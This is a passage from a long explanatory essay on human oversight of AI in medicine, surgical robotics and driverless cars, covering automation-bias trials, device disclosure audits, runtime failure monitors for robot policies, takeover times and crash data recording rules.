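Doctors might do better if they learned how language models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

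Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect the physicians from the errors.

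A follow-up trial was more encouraging. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, both based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

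Without explaining the diagnosis, the traffic light showed physicians which recommendations to examine more closely, which the heat maps had failed to do. Qazi and colleagues tested it together with the general accuracy figure, so it is unclear which of them helped. The method might also work less well on a model's natural errors. ChatGPT did not make the planted errors itself, and other models can probably detect them easily, whereas models with similar training data may miss each other's natural errors.

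All of these experiments used written cases with no patient at risk, and their participants saw far more errors than a useful product would make. Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. In a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' consultations with specialists, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who did not. The doctors were apparently not copying its assessments wholesale, but the comparison does not show how they would have responded to a wrong assessment.

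### Explanation or validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that medicine should rely less on explanations and more on validation, which means testing a model on many patients and comparing its outputs with their actual conditions. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms they only partly understand, because trials have shown that the drugs work. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, takes a similar approach. It lists seven questions to ask about an AI tool, including whether its developers studied similar patients, what they compared it with and who is accountable when it fails, but none about how the model reached a particular output.

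Supporters of explanations reply that a model can pass validation for bad reasons. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* discusses a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many hospital records, with a visit from a priest as one of its strong predictors. Such a model could do well on past patients from that hospital, because staff call a priest when they expect someone to die. If visiting habits changed, or another hospital used the model, its predictions could go wrong. A list of the most influential inputs revealed this problem, which a validation study at the original hospital would have missed.

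This is a strong argument for giving explanations to researchers, who examine a model over thousands of patients and have time to ask why a priest matters. A doctor with one patient and a heat map usually does not have that time, and Jabbour and colleagues found that doctors overlooked an equally odd pattern. Even for researchers, the method has limits. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends using explanations to find bias and faults, but warns that the same inputs may dominate both correct and incorrect predictions.

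The weakness of validation is that a good average can hide poor results for a small group, such as patients over 80, just as it hid the wrong pedestrian labels in the calibration example. The remedy is to publish results for each group, which requires more validation, not more explanation. But hospitals do not always carry out such checks. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a survey in which 47.4% of hospitals had not assessed accuracy, and another in which 56.9% of hospitals that used AI had checked it for bias.

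An explanation can let clinicians add a fact about the patient that the model lacked, which no validation study can do. For example, if an early-warning system shows that its alarm was mainly due to a fast pulse, a nurse may know that the patient has just walked back from the bathroom. This is the most promising use of explanations at the bedside, and it works best when the explanation consists of measurements that staff already understand. The experiments above did not test it, because all participants were given the same written case and could know nothing else about the patient.

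On present evidence, hospitals should not rely on explanations to guard against wrong advice. Developers and auditors should use explanations to look for shortcuts in the model, and clinicians need reliable figures on how it performs for patients like theirs.

### What makers disclose

Regulators give these figures priority too, at least on paper. In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency jointly published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. They present its contents as good practice and not as binding rules (the EU's AI Act, by contrast, is law). They ask makers to tell clinicians, patients and those who buy or manage devices about:

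- the device's medical purpose, and its intended users and patients
- its inputs and outputs, and how the output should affect a clinician's judgement
- its performance, benefits and risks, with summaries of clinical studies
- the data used for training and testing, including patient groups that are poorly represented
- known biases, ways of failing and confidence intervals
- monitoring, updates and newly discovered problems.

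The principles also cover the model's "logic", or how it reaches an output, but only when this information is available and easy to understand. They also suggest targeted warnings, for example when the input has certain features. If a patient is over 80, a device could warn the doctor that its makers had tested it on few patients in that age group.

Public documents have often lacked this information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023.

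| Information | Share of summaries that included it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Number of patients or samples | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients detected) | 24.0% |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients cleared) | 22.0% |
| Assessment of bias between groups | 8.7% |
| Demographic make-up of the study population | 4.5% |
| Effect on patient outcomes | Under 1% |

For most of these devices, a doctor could not learn from the summary how well the device works for older patients. Only six summaries reported a randomised trial. One reason is that makers used the 510(k) route for 96.7% of the devices, which requires them to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market but does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device.

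Bias assessments appeared in 2.5% of summaries for devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those for devices cleared from 2021 onwards. But the share of summaries that reported the results of a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

Lin and colleagues also found 489 reports of adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death, all involving only 36 of the devices. The other 655 devices may have caused no problems, or nobody may have reported the problems they caused. A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion might not recognise the error as a device problem.

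Audit results can differ widely depending on what is counted. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* cites a review of 692 devices in which 1.9% had a linked peer-reviewed publication. Lin and colleagues found publications for 39.4%, probably because they searched medical databases for each device by name. A hospital buyer willing to do the same can therefore learn more than the summaries contain. The makers may also have given the FDA unpublished data. Because all 691 devices predate the 2024 principles, the audit cannot show whether makers now follow them.

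### A surgical robot that puts its next step into words

A doctor can take a few minutes to look up a diagnostic tool's record, but a surgeon supervising a robot with a learned policy has only seconds. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a system that at least outputs its next step in words before acting. It uses two networks to control a da Vinci robot, which surgeons normally operate by hand. A planner chooses the next step and puts it into words, and a motion policy turns the words into movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes how the two networks work together.

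1. Every three seconds, the planner processes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera that shows the surgical site.
2. It produces a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube", a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right", and a flag that indicates whether a correction is necessary.
3. If the flag is on, the motion policy receives only the corrective instruction. Otherwise it receives only the task instruction.
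4. The motion policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and two wrist cameras, and generates about two seconds of movement.

The training data consisted of more than 18,000 short demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, according to *ImitateCholec*. In some, the operator deliberately started from a mistake, such as a missed grasp, and then corrected it. Learning to recover matters because the procedure has 17 steps. If each step succeeded 99% of the time and no error could be repaired, the whole procedure would succeed only 84% of the time.

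Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight other pig gallbladders, also outside the body. The robot clipped and cut the tubes leading from each gallbladder, which is one stage of the operation, but did not remove the gallbladder itself. It completed all 17 steps of this stage on all eight without anyone correcting it, although people loaded the clips and changed its tools. It was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison. With eight successes in eight attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 63% to 100%.

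The robot made mistakes during the procedure and corrected them. A video on the *SRT-H* project page shows the clip applier closing in on both tubes at once until a corrective instruction redirects it to one. A person can correct the robot in the same way, and Danford (2025) reports that it responded to spoken commands such as "grab the gallbladder head". In many driving models, changing the text hardly changes the path, but here words can redirect the arm. Spoken commands are therefore a real means of control, although a demonstration does not show how reliably the robot follows them.

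The instructions show what the robot will do next but not why. An instruction to cut the left tube would read the same whether or not the robot had identified that tube correctly, and cutting the main bile duct by mistake is one of the most feared injuries in gallbladder surgery. The planner chose the right next step 97% of the time and was right about whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction out of 18 only 70% of the time. A wrong correction while the robot is reaching for tissue may waste only a few seconds, because the planner soon issues another, but a cut can't be undone. The robot already pauses for someone to replace the clip applier with the cutter, and a surgeon could use that pause to confirm which tube it is about to cut.

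Other surgical tasks have proved harder. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) tested a later model, GR00T-H, on a 29-step suturing sequence, also on tissue outside the body. The steps succeeded 64% of the time on average, but those that involved cutting succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time. On a separate suturing benchmark, the model completed the whole task in 25% of attempts. Its performance on living tissue, which bleeds and moves, is still unknown.

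## Detecting failure during operation and handing over to a person

Nobody can check each of a robot's movements before it happens, so engineers run a second program alongside the policy to detect when a task is going wrong. This program, called a runtime monitor, collects a signal and turns it into a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor triggers a fallback, such as stopping the machine or calling a person. The alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to work, and the fallback has to be safe in the machine's current state. In the Cruise crash, for example, pulling over was not a safe fallback.

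### What a monitor measures

The simplest monitors check whether the sensors are working. If a camera sends exactly the same image ten times in a row, it has probably frozen. These checks are reliable and need little computation, but they miss failures that happen while the sensors are working, such as a robot dropping a glass.

Other monitors check whether the policy is consistent. Many robot models generate movements partly at random, so a monitor can generate several movements from the same image and measure how much they differ. According to *SAFE* (2025), generating ten movements instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and a variant, π0-FAST, 2.2 times slower. A policy can also be consistently wrong. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle and measured how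 much the model's actions varied when they shifted the image slightly. The variation was no better than chance at identifying the steps just before a failure.

A separate vision-language model can watch the robot and judge whether it is succeeding, but it may be too slow. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one such model in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, and it took 2.3 seconds per judgement. A robotaxi at 17 mph would travel nearly 18 metres in that time. The paper's own detector took a thousandth of a second and was more accurate. It uses the policy's activations, which the robot has to compute anyway.

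### Detectors for learned policies

SAFE, the detector from the 2025 paper of the same name, feeds the activations from a policy's last layer at each step into a network of one or two layers, which outputs a failure score. It was trained on successful and failed runs of many tasks, then tested on tasks it had not seen. Detecting failures on unseen tasks matters because a general-purpose robot will constantly receive new tasks, and nobody can collect failures for each one.

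In one simulator, a successful run ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed run continues until time runs out. A detector that only counted seconds would have looked perfect, so the researchers cut all runs of a task to the same length before scoring them.

In simulation, a failed run of an unseen task got a higher score than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative method and 50% for guessing. On a real arm, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, and no method exceeded 64% on unseen tasks. They suggest the results were lower because the real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

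SAFE's training treats every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. Park and colleagues instead trained their detector to find the most suspicious moment in each failed run and score it above the most suspicious moment in a successful one. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. On a real robot arm moving cubes, SAFE's simpler version scored 99% on familiar tasks and 80% on unseen ones, while the new detector scored 97% and 91%. But in a set of kitchen tasks, SAFE did better on the unseen tasks than on the familiar ones, so results from a few tasks can be erratic.

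Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, needed no failures for training. They fitted a linear probe to π0.5's activations to estimate how much of the task remains, and compared the estimate with the clock:

score = p − (1 − t/μ).

Here p is the estimated share of the task remaining, t is the time elapsed and μ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs average 20 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain after 15 seconds. If the probe's estimate is then 60%, the score is 0.35. The score also rises with time alone, so some late alarms may show little more than that the robot is taking too long.

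The table shows the share of failures each detector had caught by different points in a run, with thresholds that gave false alarms in 5% of successful runs. The test used 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, estimates progress from video. The researchers trained it further on the same successes and failures as SAFE.

| Detector | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
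|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, simple network | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, network with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, further trained | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Every detector missed almost a quarter or more of the failures, and none had caught 40% of them by the halfway point. Some of this delay is unavoidable, since a robot that drops a cup at the end of a task may have done nothing wrong until then.

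Some failures barely show in the activations. On a real robot arm, the progress probe scored 0.87 at separating good moments from bad ones when the arm stacked blocks, but only 0.26 when it poured coffee beans (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Bhardwaj and colleagues note that spilled beans take up very little of the image. Oddly, the pouring score rose to 0.84 when they left that task out of the probe's training, so neither pouring score is strong evidence.

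Two movements from the same position can have very different results, so a monitor that examines only the current scene cannot predict which result will follow. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a network to predict how the scene will look to its failure detector after the robot carries out its next planned movements. The monitor raises an alarm if it rates either the current scene or the predicted one as too risky. Giving the predictor movements from a different run of the same task lowered its balanced accuracy from 76% to 67%, which shows that it uses the planned movements as well as the image.

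Liu and colleagues also show that reporting accuracy without timing is misleading. With OpenVLA, an earlier monitor called FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 81%, but its first alarm came on average 81% of the way through a failed run, counting a missed failure as 100%. ReAP had a slightly lower balanced accuracy of 77%, but its first alarm came on average 33% of the way through. Early alarms can also be unreliable. With π0, a method called Diff-DAgger raised its first alarm 16% of the way through, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. On three real tasks, ReAP's balanced accuracy ranged from 71% to 90%. Its alarms did not stop the robot, so the experiment does not show how many failures a stop would have prevented.

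The best detection rate comes from surgical tasks. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on successful demonstrations to predict what the camera should show shortly after a given series of commands. A large difference between the prediction and the actual image suggests a fault, such as a slipping needle. With the camera on the robot's wrist, the main version caught 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. Over four training runs, the averages were 93.4% and 4.7%. The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by forcing the gripper open, and natural failures may be harder to detect. When they replayed the recordings as if live, the alarm came on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began, which is soon enough to save a dropped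 needle but too late to prevent a wrong cut.

### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a threshold that limits false alarms, without any assumption about what failures look like. Engineers run the robot until they have N successful runs that they did not use for training. They note the highest score in each run and sort these peaks from smallest to largest. For a target false-alarm rate α, Huang and colleagues set the threshold to the peak at position

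k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a target of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest peak.

If nothing distinguishes a new successful run from the 99 others, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The peak exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. SAFE and several of its successors use a more elaborate version, in which the threshold changes during the run.

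Basing the threshold on each run's peak score is essential. Mahato and Ren instead set theirs so that 5% of individual steps would exceed it, which allows several warnings in a run of many steps. Their best probe ranked the steps before a failure above other steps 97% of the time, but it still gave an average of 3.3 separate warnings per run on undisturbed images. Some of those warnings may have been right, because OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 undisturbed runs in their main test, but few operators would tolerate three interruptions per task.

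*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) stresses that the guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor will detect failures. A monitor that produced random numbers would meet the 5% target but catch only about 5% of failures. The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of calibration runs. With one set of 99, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 9%. If a robot has two monitors, each with a 5% threshold, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm can reach 10%.

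The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new run is enough like the calibration runs that shuffling them together would make no difference. A new environment breaks this assumption. Suppose engineers calibrate a care robot in a bright kitchen and a family then uses it in a dim one. The darker images may raise the scores of good runs, so that far more than 5% of them exceed the threshold. They may also lower the scores of bad runs, so that failures go unnoticed. SAFE calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on unseen ones, and false alarms exceeded the target on three of its five benchmarks.

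Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to reduce this problem by adding runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. They measured F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and averaged it over false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%. On a real robot arm controlled by π0, F1 rose from 0.41 with SAFE to 0.54 with the extra data. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the test runs failed. With π0-FAST, the new method scored 0.81 and did better than always predicting failure, while SAFE did not. The researchers acknowledge that the extra data do not restore the formal guarantee, and that the detector could still fail under changes unlike those they tried.

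### Why most alarms can be false

As in the pneumonia example, the rarer the problem, the smaller the share of alarms that are correct, so if robots seldom fail, most alarms will be false even with a good detector and a valid threshold. Suppose a fleet of robots performs 1,000 tasks and fails 20 of them. A detector that catches 90% of failures raises 18 true alarms. If it also raises false alarms in 5% of the 980 successful tasks, that adds 49 false ones. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, are correct.

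Published tests can hide this problem because they often contain as many failures as successes. In such a test, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be right. This share falls as engineers make a robot more reliable, even with the same detector. A stricter threshold helps. If false alarms fell to 1% and detection stayed at 90%, about 65% of alarms would be right. However, a stricter threshold usually catches fewer failures too.

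If one person handles these 67 alarms in an eight-hour shift, an alarm arrives about every seven minutes and nearly three out of four are false, so the person will probably learn to dismiss them quickly. Two failures also produce no alarm.

Whether 27% is acceptable depends on how disruptive or dangerous it is to respond to an alarm. If the robot can pause for ten seconds while someone glances at a video, catching 18 broken glasses may justify 49 unnecessary pauses. If each alarm makes a car brake hard in traffic, the false alarms could cause more harm than the failures, a concern Uber's engineers had in Tempe.

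### How long a person needs

According to *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022), safety engineers have usually relied on a human operator as the last fallback, as with aircraft autopilots. This works if the person has time to understand the situation. A pilot at cruising altitude often has minutes, but a driver may have only a second or two.

Drivers vary widely in how quickly they take over. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers who were under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after the car asked them to. At 70 mph, a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer one. Drivers also don't regain full control as soon as they take the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover before their steering became stable.

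These times apply when the car alerts the supervisor. Noticing a problem without an alert is harder, because people are bad at watching for rare events. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, observers watched a clock-like pointer for an occasional double jump, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. The Tempe operator's phone made it harder for her to notice a problem, but an operator without a phone would also have struggled to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

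The monitor has to detect a fault, and the person has to respond, before the fault causes harm. If a surgical monitor needs one second to detect a slipping grasp and the surgeon needs another second to react, the robot keeps moving for two seconds after the fault begins. The software therefore has to act first, for example by holding the instrument still, and let the surgeon decide what to do next. Similarly, if a robotaxi can stop safely by itself, a person can take a minute to make a decision that would otherwise have to be made in two seconds.

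In some emergencies, an orderly handover is impossible. Rueß imagines a robotic copilot that has to take control from a human pilot when smoke fills the cockpit, while its sensors may be giving contradictory readings. A design that depends on an orderly handover would fail in this case.

### Remote advice and remote driving

When a robotaxi with no driver gets stuck, the person who helps is usually in an office. SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation, distinguishes two kinds of help. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice, such as which lane is open, and the car's software keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates or brakes the car in real time.

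Remote driving depends heavily on the connection. If video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator and a command takes 0.1 seconds to return, a car at 30 mph travels 4 metres before it can respond to anything in the picture, even if the operator reacts instantly. The operator also cannot feel the car move and may have a poor view to the sides. Low speed reduces these problems but does not remove them, and Tesla's robotaxis have crashed while remote operators were driving them.

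A delay of a few seconds matters much less with remote assistance than with remote driving, because the car can wait and its software can still brake for a pedestrian. But the car may act on a wrong answer from the remote assistant, as it did with the school bus in Austin, so calling the answer "advice" understates the assistant's influence. Companies that report only how often people drive their cars remotely therefore leave out an important part of human control.

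### What the person needs to see

Most of the detectors above output a single number. A supervisor who sees a failure score of 0.83 knows that something may be wrong, but not whether the robot has dropped a glass or is about to hit someone. The separate scores in ReAP could help a little, because they distinguish a problem that is already visible from a risky next movement.

Suppose a care robot stops in a hallway with a glass in its gripper. The person who receives the alarm needs live video so that they can check the scene instead of relying on the software's description. They also need to know why the alarm went off ("the task is 40 seconds behind schedule"), what the robot will do if nobody answers ("put the glass down in 30 seconds") and what they can tell it to do instead. A long account of the robot's reasoning would use up the time they have to decide.

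How a system handles answers matters as much as the display. In a case like the one in Austin, a wrong "no" may endanger a child, whereas answering "yes" by mistake delays the passenger by a minute. The company could require a second person to agree before a car drives past a possible school bus, but let one person decide to keep the car waiting.

Human oversight is only nominal if the person is responsible for the outcome but has no realistic chance of changing it. The Tempe operator had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, but the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Oversight can also be nominal when no single decision is urgent, for example if one person has to approve so many requests that they accept nearly all of them unread. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system much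 as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

A company can test its human oversight by inserting simulated faults into ordinary shifts, without warning, and counting how many the supervisors correct in time. The test should include faults that trigger no alarm, since the system depends entirely on the supervisor to catch those. If supervisors catch few of them, the company should not count human oversight as a safeguard against such faults.

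## Recording what happened for accident investigators

If the monitor and the supervisor both miss a fault, investigators have to work from what the machine saved. The NTSB could trace what Uber's software did in the Tempe crash, tenth of a second by tenth of a second, because the test car had stored its classifications and plans, which an ordinary car would not have done. Recorders can show precisely what a system did, but investigators have a harder time establishing why, especially if a single neural network was driving.

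### From the cockpit to the robot

In the 1950s, several crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, left investigators with little evidence. The Australian scientist David Warren then proposed a flight recorder that would capture pilots' voices as well as instrument readings. Modern airliners carry two recorders. One keeps the last 25 hours of flight data, such as altitude, control positions and autopilot modes, and in newer US airliners it covers 88 types of measurement. The other records cockpit sound, and in many aircraft it keeps only the last two hours. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, nobody stopped the voice recorder in time, and later sound overwrote the recording of the accident.

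Flight data can show that an autothrottle switched to HOLD, as it did in the Asiana crash, but not that the pilots failed to notice. Investigators need the voice recording and interviews with the crew to learn that. A driverless car has no crew to interview, and SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an industry standard for recorded data, notes that the driving system may hold the only record of a collision.

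Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking, steering and seat-belt data around a crash. According to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), it typically does so only if the crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so hitting a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no record. The UN rule on these recorders (published on EUR-Lex) also leaves out the vehicle's identity and location, the date and time, and information about the driver. This protects privacy but can remove important evidence. In a Santa Monica crash, for example, the speed limit changed 12 metres before the point of impact, so investigators would need the car's position to tell whether it had been speeding.

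Event data recorders suited cars with human drivers because pedal and steering data show most of what the driver did, but those data don't show what a car's software detected or planned. Alan Winfield, a robotics professor in Bristol, argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that accident investigators would need something like a flight recorder for autonomous systems, and that operating such a system without a recorder should be illegal. That year, Winfield and Marina Jirotka named this device the "ethical black box", which would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal states.

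If a care robot failed to call for help after a resident fell, an ethical black box might show that the robot had classified the resident as sitting down. This works only if the robot has an internal state that engineers can label "sitting". If a vision-language-action model controls the robot, the box could store millions of activations and still contain nothing an investigator could read.

### What the UN rules require

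On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards approved two sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), a safety case and monitoring of cars in use. There are two sets because some countries approve vehicles before sale, while others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own.

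Regulation 185 is still legally a draft and cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had expected this to happen in about a month. However, a formal notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The Global Technical Regulation has no direct effect on carmakers either. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start the process of writing some or all of it into national law, and can give notice if it decides that it cannot.

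The DSSAD keeps two kinds of record. The first is a list of time-stamped events. The *DSSAD guidance document*, GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the working group's guidance, lists events such as switching the system on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, and starting a fallback. Chen and Hynd add requests for a person to take over, detected collisions and severe faults. The entries need very little storage, so a car can keep them for a long time.

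These entries can show who or what was driving, which was in dispute after the crash in Katy, Texas. In Great Britain, if the automated system was in control, the company authorised to take responsibility for it is liable, and the person in the car is not.

The second kind is a time series, a detailed record of the seconds around a trigger such as a collision. It includes the vehicle's motion and sensor data. To capture the seconds before the trigger, the vehicle has to record continuously, overwriting old data until the trigger makes it save the recording.

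Camera images were a late addition to the list of compulsory data. The March 2026 draft left blank whether cars must save them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that in April the working group agreed to make them mandatory, from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. Amendments summarised by GlobalAutoRegs inserted the word "Mandatory" into the draft in May, with no mention of a different interval. The list of final changes for June, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), refers only to amended "data recording specifications", which most likely means the same insertion. If so, the text that the forum approved requires the 14 seconds of images.

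The seconds after the trigger matter because a car can do further harm after a collision, as Cruise's robotaxi did when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

The data may be stored in the car or elsewhere. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance that anyone entitled to the data should be able to retrieve it through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. A car with manual controls must also show on its own display when someone switched the system on or off, although data protection rules may restrict access to the exact times.

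Storage must also survive the accident. In February 2026, the working group agreed on wording for power and communication failures but had not decided whether storage should resist fire, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

### From a log to a cause

Chen and Hynd work for TRL, a British transport research company that advised the UK government on what the DSSAD should record. Their team listed the data an automated car could supply and asked collision investigators which items were essential and which were nice to have. They drafted a specification for each essential item and checked it against existing standards. They also developed a framework for analysing the time series to find inconsistencies between the system's planned actions, the car's actual behaviour and the manufacturer's safety claims.

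An investigator can apply this approach by asking what the system observed, what it decided, how the vehicle moved, and what would have been appropriate.

In an invented example, a robotaxi is travelling at 12 metres per second (27 mph) along a street with a 30 mph limit. A woman walks out between two parked cars, and the robotaxi hits her. The log, simplified here, has an entry for each important change.

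| Seconds from impact | What the system observed | What it decided | How the car moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | Pedestrian on the kerb, 46 m ahead | Keep speed | 12.0 m/s |
| −2.5 | Pedestrian stepping off the kerb, 28 m ahead | Keep speed | 12.0 m/s |
| −1.0 | Pedestrian in the car's lane, 10 m ahead | Brake hard | 12.0 m/s |
| −0.8 | Pedestrian in the car's lane, 7 m ahead | Brake hard | 12.0 m/s, starting to slow by 7 m/s every second |
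| 0 | Collision | Brake hard | 6.4 m/s |
| +0.9 | Pedestrian in front of the car | Stay still | Stopped |

The brakes appear to have worked properly. They started to slow the car 0.2 seconds after the command and then slowed it as hard as a car normally can on a dry road. If the command had come at −2.5 seconds and the car had only begun to slow at −0.8 seconds, the investigator would have suspected the brakes or the connection to them.

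Perception also seems to have worked, since the system detected the woman four seconds before impact. The investigator should check this against the camera images. If they show her stepping off the kerb 3.5 seconds before impact, rather than 2.5 as in the object list, the list was a second late.

The remaining explanation is that the system decided to brake too late. It detected her leaving the kerb but kept its speed for another 1.5 seconds. At 12 metres per second, the car travelled 2.4 metres during the 0.2-second delay before the brakes worked, and then needed 10.3 metres to stop. The system therefore had to issue the brake command at least 12.7 metres away from her, but it issued the command at 9.8 metres. A command 0.3 seconds earlier would have prevented the collision, and one at −2.5 seconds, when the system detected her leaving the kerb, would have stopped the car 15 metres short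 of her.

All of this depends on accurate clocks. If the brake controller's clock were 0.2 seconds out of step with the driving computer's, a normal delay of 0.2 seconds could appear to be zero or 0.4 seconds. Before comparing records from several components, an investigator has to check that their clocks match, for example by finding the jolt of the impact in each record.

Investigators cannot determine from the log how the system should have driven. The UN rules require it to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026) and the carmakers' association Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) disagree about much of the draft, but both told NHTSA that this comparison needs objective criteria. In the invented case, a careful driver would surely have braked when the woman stepped into the road. It is less clear whether such a driver would already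 have slowed down at −4.0, when she was only standing on the kerb. After the Santa Monica crash, Koopman objected that Waymo's model of a human driver leaves out this early caution.

### When there is no readable plan

In a modular pipeline, the investigator could also look up the pedestrian's predicted path. If the software had predicted at −2.5 that she would wait beside the parked cars, the fault was in prediction. If it had predicted that she would keep walking, the planner had failed to act on a correct prediction. Engineers could then work on the component at fault.

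An end-to-end model may have no such prediction to look up. Its only recorded decision might be the command to the brakes, and several explanations would fit the same log:

- The network's driving output may not have used the information about the woman at all. The object list could have come from a separate decoder, as in PARA-Drive.
- The network may have represented her correctly but treated her as someone who would wait.
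- It may have learned from human drivers who tend to brake late on streets like this one.
- It may have decided to brake earlier, only for another part of the software to hold the command back.

Engineers can check the last explanation most easily, by recording the network's output as well as the final command. To separate the other three, they would have to rerun the same model on the same inputs, changing one thing at a time. They might move the woman further into the road, or remove the parked cars, and see when the model brakes.

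For such a test, engineers need, in addition to a log, the exact version of the model that was in the car, the full sensor data and any random numbers the model used. If the model has a memory, they also need the memory's state at the start of the recording. Seven seconds of compressed camera images may be enough for a person to understand the scene but not for the network to produce the same output. A manufacturer could keep all of this, but an outside investigator would depend on the manufacturer to provide it or to run the test.

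A driving model that writes a reason for each decision, such as "Keeping speed because the pedestrian is waiting", would give the investigator useful leads. The investigator would still need to test whether the written reason influenced the decision, since some models' written reasons have little influence on their driving.

Regulators know about this problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2025) lists a proposal on recording for end-to-end systems that the European Commission submitted in March 2025. More recently, Japan surveyed governments and companies about regulating end-to-end driving. The survey's five topics include explainability and root cause analysis, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

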